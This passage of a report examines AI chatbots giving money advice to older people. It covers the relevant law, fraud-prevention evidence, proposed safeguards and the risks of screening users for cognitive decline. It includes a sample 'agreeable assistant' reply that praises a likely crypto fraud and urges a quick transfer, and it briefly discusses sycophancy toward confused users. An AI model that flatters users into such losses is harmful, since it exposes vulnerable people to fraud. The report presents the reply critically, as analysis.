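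Even if the Advisers Act applied to AI tools, it wouldn't cover much of what older people ask about, such as Medicare, when to claim Social Security, or whether to lend money to a nephew.

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 covers companies that give consumers financial advice on their individual circumstances, including help with debt. It bans abusive practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of consumers who can't protect their own interests or who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests. This could describe some harm to cognitively impaired users. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the law, warned banks in 2023 that they could break it if their chatbots gave wrong answers, but it doesn't appear to have used the law against a general-purpose chatbot.

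So far, American regulators have mostly acted against false claims about AI. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating how they used it. The FTC took action against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A chatbot company that advertised "expert retirement advice" without evidence could face a similar case, but it would be harder to pursue a company that gave poor answers without making such a promise.

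In 2023 the SEC proposed broader rules that would have made brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from technology that steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rules wouldn't have applied to a general-purpose chatbot whose owner was neither a broker nor an adviser.

State regulators have done more on exploitation than on AI advice. Their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), published a model law in 2016 that lets brokers and advisers delay suspicious payments and requires certain staff to report their suspicions. Most states have adopted some version of it. Some states also limit a company's ability to blame AI for harm, though a victim still has to prove that the company did something wrong. Utah doesn't let a company defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its generative AI. Since January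 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, it must act in the customer's best interest. This duty doesn't apply if the broker makes no recommendation, so Robinhood's comparison of its agents' suggestions to asking the internet or a friend may matter legally. A regulator could still treat a suggestion to buy a particular share as a recommendation, whatever the broker calls it.

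### The EU's ban on exploiting age or disability

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

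The table applies each part of the ban to two invented systems.

| Part of the ban | A bot that sells fake investments to people with dementia | An assistant that tends to agree with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or situation | Yes, it seeks out people who have trouble judging offers | Doubtful, because it treats users of all ages alike |
| Aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | Yes | Possibly, if the user would otherwise have dropped the plan |
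| Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Yes, victims lose their savings | Sometimes, though most agreeable answers do little damage |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban support the first column. They count financial loss as harm and list AI that targets older people with deceptive offers as an example of a banned practice. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

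Ordinary sycophancy probably falls outside the ban because of the word "exploits". A model that flatters a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old equally doesn't obviously exploit the older person's age, even if she is more likely to lose money as a result. But the ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. A regulator would have a much better case if the company's own tests showed that the assistant gave in more often to users who seemed confused, and the company left the model unchanged because those users came back more often. No authority appears to have brought such a case over a chatbot's answers about money.

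The Act also has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, but in consumer finance these mainly cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. Answering questions about savings does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk.

A victim can complain to a national authority under the EU's AI Act, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost only an investment couldn't claim.

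### An 80-year-old loses $45,000

An 80-year-old retired electrician has $90,000 in the bank and asks a free, general-purpose chatbot how to get more income from it. He doesn't mention that he may need to pay for assisted living within two years. The chatbot recommends a high-yield bond from a small property company and tells him it suits retirees. He opens an account with an online broker, buys $60,000 of the bonds, and loses $45,000 when the company fails, although the bond was genuine and nobody deceived him.

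In the United States, an older person who lost money by following a free chatbot's investment advice would probably bear the whole loss. A court might decide that the chatbot's owner was an investment adviser and had failed in its duty to the user. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients who sue under the Investment Advisers Act can recover what they paid for the advice, not what they lost on the investment, so a user who paid nothing would have nothing to recover under that Act.

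He could also sue the company under state law for negligent misrepresentation. He would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that he reasonably relied on the answer. The company would point to its terms of use, which probably warned him not to treat answers as professional advice. A lawyer might refuse to take such an uncertain case for $45,000.

His broker carried out his order without recommending anything, so its duty to make recommendations in his best interest didn't apply. It also had no reason to suspect exploitation. His bank followed a genuine instruction. The property company may have misled its investors, but it has little money left to pay them.

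If he lived in Britain, the ombudsman couldn't consider a complaint about a chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter. He could still complain about the investment platform, which has to follow the Consumer Duty. For many high-risk products, it must also warn customers and check that they understand the risks. If the platform skipped those steps, he might get some money back. He could also try Fatchett's argument in court, but it is untested and he would have to pay to bring the case.

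He would be much better protected if the same answer had come from an assistant that an authorised British firm used to give advice. The firm would have had to ask how soon he might need the money before recommending anything, and it couldn't blame the company that built the model. The ombudsman could order the firm to pay his full loss, since the limit on awards is above £400,000. American customers of a broker's or adviser's own assistant would also have a real claim, usually in arbitration.

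A small Canadian case suggests how courts might treat a firm that blames its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages.

If the bond was fake, the electrician would usually get nothing back from an American bank, because he authorised the transfer himself and banks must generally refund only unauthorised ones. British banks must normally refund victims of bank transfer fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless he was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect himself. Evidence of cognitive impairment could therefore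 help him get his money back.

This British protection covers transfers between British accounts. If he first bought cryptocurrency in his own name and then sent it to the criminals, his bank wouldn't have to refund him under these rules.

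## What could an AI assistant do to protect an older user?

An assistant could ask about a payment before helping with it, say plainly when a plan looks bad, and slow down transfers that can't be reversed. Banks and public agencies have tried similar measures, and some worked. But none of their trials involved a chatbot or gave separate results for people with cognitive impairment.

### Asking before answering

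When a user mentions a new investment or an unusual payment, the assistant could ask who suggested it, whether there is a deadline, and whether anyone told them to keep it secret. The models in Powdthavee's study warned strongly about fraud when they had a full description of the scheme, so asking for missing facts should help an assistant catch more fraud.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the safety of AI advice depends on the user's circumstances. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about money and health, and had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the rating model knew nothing about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

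The researchers then included as many as five personal details in the questions. The gap remained whether they chose details that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. The size of the gap is uncertain because an AI did the rating. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can't rely on what users volunteer, and that it needs to use the facts well once it has them.

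A single question can be very informative. Suppose one in ten people who write about a friend's investment fund are the target of a fraud. Of these targets, 90% have never met the friend, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a user says she has never met him:

chance of fraud = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If she says she has met him, the chance of fraud falls to about 1%. But criminals coach their victims. If half of the targets who have never met the friend say they have, the chance of fraud after a "yes" is 6%, which is high when someone's life savings are at stake. These figures are invented, but they show why an assistant should keep checking after a reassuring answer.

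Questions take up honest users' time and can feel like an interrogation. An assistant could keep them for new recipients and large sums, and ask only one or two at a time. A person with memory problems may not remember how she met the friend she wants to pay, so the assistant should treat "I'm not sure" as a reason to wait.

### Plain disagreement, fewer choices and a note to keep

If the assistant thinks a plan is bad, it should say so in the first sentence, before any instructions. In the MIT experiments on financial misconceptions, a chatbot that argued against a belief weakened it far more than one that only discussed it. NAPSA's *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (2025), from the American association for adult protective services, advises staff to be firm, direct and empathetic with people scammers have targeted, and not to blame them. Plain disagreement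 will sometimes offend a user whose plan is sound. It also fails if a user with a bad plan opens a new chat and words the question more favourably.

Showing two or three options at a time could help people who find comparisons tiring. The evidence is indirect. Ishibashi and colleagues suggested that comparing five songs was demanding for older participants, but they didn't test a shorter list. A short list also has a drawback, which is that it gives the assistant more influence, because the user may never learn about a better product that was left out. The assistant should offer to show the rest, and should always include leaving the money where it is as an option.

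After a long conversation, the assistant could write a dated note with the decision, the main reason for it and whom to ring with doubts. Research on fraud education suggests that reminders help. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, gave some American adults a short video or text about investment fraud, then asked everyone to consider three investments, two of which showed signs of fraud. The lesson made people less susceptible, but after three months the effect remained only in those who had also got a reminder. A note might help people with memory loss even more, though this is an inference. But if the advice was wrong, the note would preserve the mistake, and a dishonest carer could read it or throw it away.

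The assistant can also send the user to a source she can reach without its help or the friend's. In *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, Huffman (2026) recommends placing the call yourself. The number printed on a bank card is safer than one from a search or a chatbot, which could be wrong.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an independent living facility, many of whom checked suspicious messages with relatives they trusted. They first had to notice that a message was suspicious, and an assistant could help with that. A call to the bank may still fail if the criminals have told the victim what to say.

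### An urgent offer, answered two ways

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with $180,000 in savings writes, "My friend has got me a place in his crypto fund, but it closes on Friday. He's doubled his money. How do I move my $180,000 across?"

An agreeable assistant might answer, "How exciting, and well done for putting your savings to work! As the fund closes on Friday, it's best to start today. Open an account with a cryptocurrency exchange, have your passport ready, and ask your bank to raise your transfer limit. Remember that cryptocurrency can go down as well as up."

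A protective assistant might answer, "Please don't send any money yet. Quick profits and a short deadline are common signs of investment fraud, though I can't tell whether this is one. Have you met your friend in person? Has he asked you to keep this private? Whatever the answers, please ring your bank on the number printed on your card and tell them what you've told me."

The protective answer puts the most important point first, so she will see it even if she reads only one line. It describes the Friday deadline as a warning sign, whereas the agreeable answer gives it as a reason to hurry.

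Both answers contain a warning, but the one in the agreeable answer is about cryptocurrency in general, not this fund. The agreeable answer also suggests raising the transfer limit, which might have slowed the loss if left in place.

The protective answer doesn't call the friend a criminal, because he may be genuine and she might stop listening if she felt she had to defend him. Its two questions cover the facts most likely to change the advice. The friend may have coached her on what to say, so the answer then gives her one thing to do that doesn't depend on her replies.

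If the fund and its deadline are real, she could miss the investment because of this caution. That is a much smaller harm than losing her savings, and she could invest in cryptocurrency elsewhere the following week.

### Limits on what the assistant can do with money

ChatGPT's finance feature has read-only access, so it can't send money from an account. Perplexity, a rival assistant, also lets paying subscribers link their bank accounts, according to The Next Web. Read-only access protects users from an assistant that misunderstands an instruction or obeys a criminal's message, but it doesn't stop users from sending money themselves. It also prevents the assistant from paying a forgotten bill, which may be one of the things people in early decline need most.

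A spending limit slows a loss. At $2,000 a week, the woman's friend would need 90 weeks to take her $180,000. But he could ask her to raise the limit, so an increase should take effect only after a delay. British gambling sites already let customers lower a deposit limit at once but make them wait 24 hours to raise it. However, a low limit can make it hard for the user to pay for an emergency, such as a broken boiler.

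A waiting period makes most sense for payments that are hard to reverse. Someone who buys a faulty kettle by card can often dispute the charge, and OpenAI designed ChatGPT Wallet to preserve card protections for eligible disputes. A cryptocurrency transfer has no such protection. An assistant could therefore buy groceries immediately but wait three days before sending cryptocurrency to a new recipient. The delay would give the user time to talk to someone, though a criminal can keep reassuring the user during the wait.

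The assistant could ask an older user to confirm a payment on another day, which could catch decisions she made when tired or under pressure. An open question, such as "Who is this money going to, and what is it for?", would test her understanding of the payment better than a yes-or-no question. But the check could stop a payment she needs to make, such as a roofer's deposit, if she has forgotten what it is for. No published trial appears to have tested confirmation on another day.

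| Safeguard | ChatGPT | Robinhood's trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Yes, in the finance feature | No, because the agents can trade |
| Approval before each payment or trade | Always, in ChatGPT Wallet | If the customer chooses it |
| Spending limit | Not yet, but OpenAI expects users to set limits in future | Customers can cap how much an agent trades at a time |
| Waiting period or second-day confirmation | Apparently not | Apparently not |
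| Trusted contact | For self-harm, not money | Brokers must ask customers to name one, but this isn't part of the agent |

### Cancel buttons worked better than warnings

The best evidence on payment screens comes from an experiment reported in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). In a mock banking app, 8,958 British adults each assessed three invented payment requests, involving a kitchen refit, a second-hand laptop and a tax bill. One request was fraudulent and two were legitimate, and participants earned rewards for telling them apart.

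| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings, plus prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or ring the bank | 10% | about 43% |
| Warnings only on risky payments | no clear change | 65% |
| Warnings only on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

Messages about how much money people could lose worked less well, cutting fraudulent payments by about 18% (roughly four percentage points). By the third request the messages had stopped working, probably because people no longer paid attention to them, while the buttons still worked.

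The buttons helped people aged 55 and over most, reducing their fraudulent payments by about 16 percentage points. But participants aged 65 and over were already very cautious. After adjustment for income and gender, they completed 23 percentage points fewer legitimate payments than those aged 18 to 24.

Abandoned legitimate payments matter more in real life, where far fewer than one in three requests are fraudulent. The best version of the app cut fraudulent payments by 18 percentage points and legitimate ones by 7. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, people would abandon about 390 legitimate payments for every fraud the app prevented. If the bank used this version only for suspicious payments, and one in ten of those were fraudulent, people would abandon between three and four legitimate payments per fraud prevented. The true numbers are probably lower, because Akesson and colleagues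 told participants to expect fraud, which may have made them warier.

An assistant could easily offer the same buttons, "Not now" and "Ring my bank", whenever it helps with a payment. They might work less well for the woman, because she had spent two months getting to know her friend, and nobody in the experiment had that kind of history with the laptop seller.

### What bank staff achieved with training

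BankSafe is a course that teaches bank employees to recognise and report the financial exploitation of older customers. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) describes a six-month pilot with more than 1,800 employees in 11 states. Trained staff prevented losses of $900,915, an average of $865 per employee, compared with $54,384, or $70 per employee, for untrained staff.

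One customer had a large effect on that result, avoiding a loss of $500,000 according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*. Without that case, trained staff would have saved about $385 each, still more than five times as much as untrained staff. AARP describes a comparison group but doesn't mention random assignment, so the trained branches may already have been more alert. It also gives no figure for legitimate payments that staff delayed by mistake.

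Bank employees who suspected exploitation often delayed the transaction or put a hold on the account. A chatbot with read-only access can't do either. Staff may also see a nervous customer with an impatient nephew beside her, while a chatbot has only her typed request. But a customer may tell a chatbot about a plan weeks before she visits her bank.

### How long warnings last

The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an experiment with people who had fallen for telephone scams. Volunteers rang some of them to warn them about a type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher rang to offer help with a fake government grant for a $279 fee. People who had received a warning were less likely to accept without hesitation. A warning about the same type of scam worked only at two weeks, but a warning about a different type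 still worked at four.

Mass warnings may be less effective. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* found no significant effect when a Danish bank sent a warning to its customers over 40.

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial with victims of American mail fraud, such as fake lotteries. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, worked with postal inspectors who had intercepted victims' payments to scammers. They split 2,253 addresses into three groups, then checked which ones sent another payment over the next four months.

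| Mailing | Addresses | Responded to another scam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter explaining the scam | 763 | 26.2% |
| The letter, a brochure and four further mailings | 724 | 23.5% |

The full campaign reduced repeat victimisation by about five percentage points. The journal version, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), reports this reduction as statistically significant (*p* = 0.029). The smaller effect of the single letter could easily be due to chance. An earlier conference abstract, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), reported a relative reduction of 22.4% for the full campaign, but the counts in the final report give about 18%.

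Some of the mailings arrived during the four months of monitoring, so the trial doesn't show how long the effect lasts after the mailings stop. Among people over 80 who answered a follow-up survey, 37% of those who received the campaign responded to another scam, the same share as those who didn't receive it. Only about 127 people over 80 answered the survey, so the campaign may still help at that age.

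A chatbot has an advantage over a letter because it can warn someone while she is deciding, but it has less authority than a federal law enforcement agency. Victims of these mail scams typically sent $20 to $40 at a time, often repeatedly, so a late warning could still prevent most of the loss. An investment fraud can take most of someone's savings in a few transfers, so a chatbot has fewer chances to stop it.

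The victims seem to have welcomed the help. About 85% of those who answered the question wanted another alert if they paid a scammer again.

### A trusted contact for money

An AI assistant could alert a relative, and ChatGPT already has much of what this would require. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name one person, who must accept the role within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case, and the contact gets a brief message that doesn't include any of the chat. The feature doesn't cover fraud or other money problems.

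OpenAI could extend it to large payments that look fraudulent. A second person might help a lot, because victims often tell nobody. In the mail trial, 64% to 75% of the victims who answered the question hadn't discussed the scam with anyone. AARP cites research in which potential victims avoided a loss more than half the time when a third party intervened, though people may step in more often when a scam is easy to spot.

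A family member was responsible in 70% of the cases in which BankSafe staff saved money, according to Next Avenue. To reduce the risk of theft by a relative, the assistant could ask the user to name two people from different households, then alert both without giving either access to her account.

Alerts also reduce the user's privacy, and false ones could embarrass her or start a family argument. The company would need many reviewers. If OpenAI flagged one in 1,000 of the 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about money each month, its staff would have 200,000 cases a month to review. Companies would therefore have to limit alerts to a small number of serious cases, such as a large transfer to someone the user has never met.

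### AI scam checkers and older users

Researchers have tested several AI tools against scams, but few of the tests focus on older people.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) compared people who had AI help identifying scam messages with people who had none. The help improved accuracy even among younger participants, who rated it less useful. People who were better at spotting scams also rated the help more highly, so it may appeal least to the people who need it. The oldest age group began at 45, so the study provides little evidence about people in their 70s.

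Practising with an AI may help older adults recognise fraud. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), older participants took part in simulated frauds with a language model playing some of the roles. They identified more signs of fraud than a control group did. The study did not measure whether they later kept their money.

A checker that reads someone's messages also raises privacy concerns. In *Understanding Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Use in Financial Decisions*, Allahvirdi, Zahabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 39 people with an average age of 63. Nearly two thirds were likely to trust AI to spot scams, but about half were uncomfortable with AI having access to their financial data. The sample was small and 95% female, so these percentages are rough.

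*Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) proposes a partial solution, a small language model that runs on the user's device and updates a risk score after each message. The researchers trained and tested it on invented conversations, and real scammers may be less predictable.

### How a developer could test the safeguards

A developer could have one language model play an older user and another act as the assistant. Researchers already simulate scams in a similar way. In one conversation from *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a model playing a fraudster persuaded a model playing the victim to make a test deposit within seven turns.

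The developer would write pairs of cases that look alike at first. One could be the 82-year-old who wants to give her grandson $70,000 towards a house. In the other, the "grandson" is a criminal who contacted her from a new number. The simulated users would then behave in different ways:

| Simulated user | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| Gives all the facts at the start | Whether the assistant recognises the fraud at all |
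| Leaves out the warning signs but answers questions honestly | Whether it asks the right questions |
| Leaves them out and gives coached answers | Whether it accepts reassurance too easily |
| Repeats the question or forgets the assistant's objection | Whether it gives way the second or third time |
| Argues that the assistant is being insulting | Whether it drops a justified warning |

Two rates would summarise the results:

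missed-scam rate = scams the assistant helps with before it challenges them ÷ all scams tested

false-alarm rate = sound plans it refuses, delays or calls fraudulent ÷ all sound plans tested

The developer needs to measure the rates of both missed scams and false alarms, because an assistant that called every plan a fraud would miss no scams but be useless. A brief question shouldn't count as a false alarm, but the developer should record how many questions honest users had to answer. Separate results for each kind of user would show whether the assistant performs poorly with people who forget or leave things out, even if its average is good.

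A model simulating a user with memory loss may produce a caricature, or accept good advice more readily than a real person would. Researchers could compare the simulations with conversations that people with mild cognitive impairment have agreed to share.

The next step would be a test in which older adults, with and without impairment, use the assistant to manage pretend money while an actor plays the fraudster. The test should include some mistaken warnings, to see whether people ignore the assistant afterwards. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) similarly tested live AI warnings during a simulated call from a fake prosecutor.

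### Why every user should get these safeguards

The FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers has no age threshold, and an assistant's safeguards shouldn't have one either. Safeguards that switched on at 65 would miss a 58-year-old with early dementia and annoy a retired accountant who needs no help.

Labels can also distort advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that adding "I am a woman" to a message changed the investments GPT-5.2 recommended. Labeling a user as elderly might likewise lead a model to recommend too little risk or talk down to her.

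Safeguards would be better based on the payment than on the user's age. An assistant should question and delay a $60,000 cryptocurrency transfer to a new recipient whether the sender is 35 or 85, but it need not do either for a regular electricity bill. People would also get used to the checks while they were well, so nobody would have to persuade them to accept new restrictions after their judgment had declined.

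The main objection is that the safeguards would delay people who don't need them and lead some to abandon payments. That is a good reason to keep the strictest measures for large, irreversible transfers, and to let any user loosen them after a short delay. Some people with impairment would still need more protection than these defaults provide. They or their families could choose lower limits and longer waits, ideally while the person can still take part in the decision.

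## Should an assistant try to detect cognitive decline in its user?

An assistant shouldn't secretly assess its users for cognitive decline. If its tests were about as accurate as today's, more than half of the older people it flagged would probably not have cognitive decline, and people who were flagged could lose their privacy or control of their money. The case is stronger for monitoring that people choose while they are well, and for checks on risky payments, which don't require assessing anyone's mind.

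### Signs in speech, chats and bank records

Alzheimer's disease changes how people talk, often early on. They pause more, have trouble finding words, repeat themselves and use vague expressions, according to *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An assistant that stores past conversations could compare how a user talks now with how she used to talk, which a doctor meeting her for the first time can't do.

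These signs also have innocent explanations. Someone who asks the same question three times in a day may have forgotten the answer or may just dislike it. Word-finding trouble can come from writing in a second language. A husband and wife may share an account.

Typed messages don't contain pauses, but an app could record typing rhythm instead. *Keying Into Cognition* found that smartphone typing gives some indication of processing speed and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). Its participants had mood disorders and weren't a sample of older adults.

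In the most relevant study, *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), 153 Americans aged 55 and over typed answers to a chatbot's questions about their work, friendships and memories. The chatbot also asked directly about problems such as getting lost in familiar places. Before the interview, each person answered yes or no to the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?", and 53 said yes.

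The researchers developed their methods on 122 of the participants, then tried to predict the answers of the other 31. The best method that used only the interviews, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, got 23 right, or 74% (95% confidence interval 57% to 86%). Guessing "no" for everyone would have got 20 right. The 74% was the best result from 18 combinations of model and method, and the worst was 48%, so luck probably helped. A separate model that used questionnaires, a short mental task and personality scores got 27 right, but some of the questionnaires covered nearly the same thing as the question it was predicting.

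Gautam and colleagues also tried to predict other scores from the interviews. The best models explained about 22% of the variation in neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and 17% to 19% in three questionnaires about decline and daily functioning, but less than 6% in a timed letter-comparison task, the only objective test of thinking. The interviews therefore seem to have predicted how people saw themselves better than how well they could think.

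People's yes-or-no answers about whether they have noticed cognitive decline are a poor prediction target for a program meant to protect their finances. A person with dementia who hasn't noticed any decline would answer "no", and a program that predicted "no" would be scored as correct even though it failed to detect her dementia.

Speech contains more information than text, but detection accuracy varies with the recordings. Cui and colleagues' system was 89% accurate at distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in an English-language dataset where everyone described the same picture. It was 86% accurate at sorting speakers in one Chinese dataset into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's groups. In a newer Chinese dataset, also with three groups, accuracy fell to 64% when people talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, which is the task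 closest to an ordinary chat.

Bank records can show changes years before a customer is reported to have lost financial capacity. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,742 people whose representatives had reported such a loss to a large British bank with 50,226 similar customers, using records from the ten years before the report. On average, the first group began to spend more often on charity, insurance and household bills about ten years before the report. They cut back on travel about eight years before it and on hobbies about seven years before. Financial errors, such as lost cards and forgotten PINs, increased only in the last two years.

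These are differences between groups, and most are too small to identify anyone. In the last five years, customers who later lost capacity asked for about 0.002 more PIN resets a month, or one extra reset every 42 years. A drop in hotel bookings could equally be due to a physical problem such as bad knees. The study also had no medical diagnoses, and some of the comparison customers may have had undetected decline.

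### Why so many flags would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 users over 65 include 100 people with dementia. A test catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It flags 170 people, of whom 80 have dementia and 90 don't, so more than half the flags are wrong. In general:

share of flags that are right = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of users who have the condition, *s* is the share of those users the test detects, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags.

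Mild impairment is harder to detect. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that speech tests caught 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment and wrongly flagged 23% of unimpaired people. In individual studies, one test caught 44% of people with mild impairment and another caught 89%. The table uses the combined figures for mild impairment and the invented test above for dementia. The numbers of people with each condition are illustrative.

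| 1,000 users | Have the condition | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, dementia | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Over 65, mild impairment | 150 | 120 | 196 | 38% |
| Adults of all ages, dementia | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Suppose 1% of the 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about money each month had dementia. If a company ran the dementia test on all 200 million, it would flag about 21 million people, nearly 20 million of them wrongly.

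*Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* (Ashish and Turner, 2026) used data from 7,268 people in an online Alzheimer's research project, of whom 7.9% said a health professional had told them they had a memory problem, mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Its model combined questionnaire answers with phone recordings of people retelling short stories. In a test on 1,817 of the participants, the model flagged 87% of those who reported a diagnosis and did not flag 75% of those who reported none, but only 23% of the people it flagged had reported a diagnosis.

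Some of the other 77% may have had an undiagnosed impairment, so the flags may have been more accurate than that figure suggests. But detecting impairment would be harder for an assistant, because its users don't retell set stories on request.

Repeating a test could reduce false flags or increase them. If the test in the first example flagged only people who failed twice, and its errors were random, it would flag 64 people with dementia and 9 without. But someone with dyslexia would probably trigger the same error both times. If a single failure in any month were enough for a flag, random errors at a 10% monthly rate would falsely flag 72% of healthy users at least once a year.

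The acceptable error rate depends on what the assistant does after flagging possible decline. A mistake does almost no harm if the assistant only gives a shorter answer, but it can do serious harm if the assistant calls the user's son or blocks access to her savings.

### Warning people before the money is gone

Doctors miss a lot of cognitive impairment. According to research cited in *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, about 40% of older people with dementia have no diagnosis, and only 8% of older Americans with mild cognitive impairment have one. Seeing a doctor earlier might reveal a treatable cause, such as depression or a drug's side effects.

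People with cognitive decline may lose their money before they are diagnosed. *Whealthcare* (Karlawish, 2016) describes Arthur Packel, whose wife Renee brought him to a memory clinic in 2006. He had missed three months of condominium fees and lost much of their life savings, either to fraud or through his own bad transactions. Renee sold their house and took the first job of her life. A warning about the missed fees would have saved the money only if the larger losses came later.

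Karlawish, a doctor at that clinic, argues that banks are better placed than doctors to notice such problems. According to Penn Memory Center's *In Washington Testimony Karlawish Calls for Federal Whealthcare Action*, he called their transaction data more "real-world" and "real-time" than cognitive tests or brain scans, and arguably cheaper. An assistant with access to a user's accounts would have much of the same data.

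Supporters of detection can add that people who don't notice their own decline won't ask for help. A system that relies on users to report a problem will miss many of those at greatest risk.

Opponents can reply that much of the protection doesn't require detection. In *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?* (Whittaker, 2026), the economist Lauren Nicholas, who led one of the studies of missed payments, recommends automatic bill payment, simpler investments and a trusted contact. Anyone can set these up at 60, without a test or the risk of a false alarm. But many people won't, and a warning may be the only prompt they get.

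### What a flag could cost the user

A guess that someone has dementia is sensitive health information, even if it is based on grocery bills. EU law generally prohibits companies from processing health data without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. The main American health privacy law covers hospitals and health insurers but usually not chatbot companies, though some states have broader laws. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (Altuna, 2026) argues that consent should be explicit, separate for each use and revocable, and that people have a right not to know their risk.

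A dementia flag could follow a user for years, which weakens supporters' comparison with the fraud scanning that card companies already do, where an alert concerns a single payment. American long-term care insurers can turn down applicants with cognitive impairment, so a leaked or sold flag could leave someone unable to insure against the cost of a nursing home.

Age discrimination is hard to avoid. If a company screened only people over 65 for cognitive decline, it would put healthy older users under suspicion because of their age. If it screened everyone, nearly all its flags would be wrong. Screening only people who ask for it would avoid both problems, but would miss people who don't think they need it.

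Many older people also want to decide for themselves who can monitor them. In a survey of 1,000 Americans aged 55 and over, about 79% rejected the idea of a caregiver consenting on their behalf (Wrigley, 2026, *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector*). Only 31% were comfortable with a hypothetical AI money manager that flags fraud, compared with 38% of caregivers in a parallel survey.

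People might also hide their difficulties. A man who knows that repeated questions trigger an alert may guess whether he paid the gas bill instead of asking a third time. He would then lose the help he needs most, and the assistant would miss a sign of his difficulty. No study appears to have measured this with chatbots, but *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigma already makes people hesitate to be screened.

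Openness may reduce these fears. The older people Hu and colleagues interviewed in China had few worries about privacy. In *I had eyes on me to help me*, people with mild cognitive impairment who had monitors at home were mostly reassured once they understood that the device showed them only as silhouettes. But they knew about the monitors, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people would feel if they discovered that an assistant had secretly assessed them.

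### The law presumes that adults can decide

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate her choice. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. American states also generally presume capacity, though their tests differ.

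Legal capacity is specific to each decision. The 78-year-old woman with $180,000 might be able to choose her weekly shopping and give her granddaughter $100, but be unable to weigh the risks of her friend's cryptocurrency fund. She might also be able to make a decision in the morning that she can't make when she is tired.

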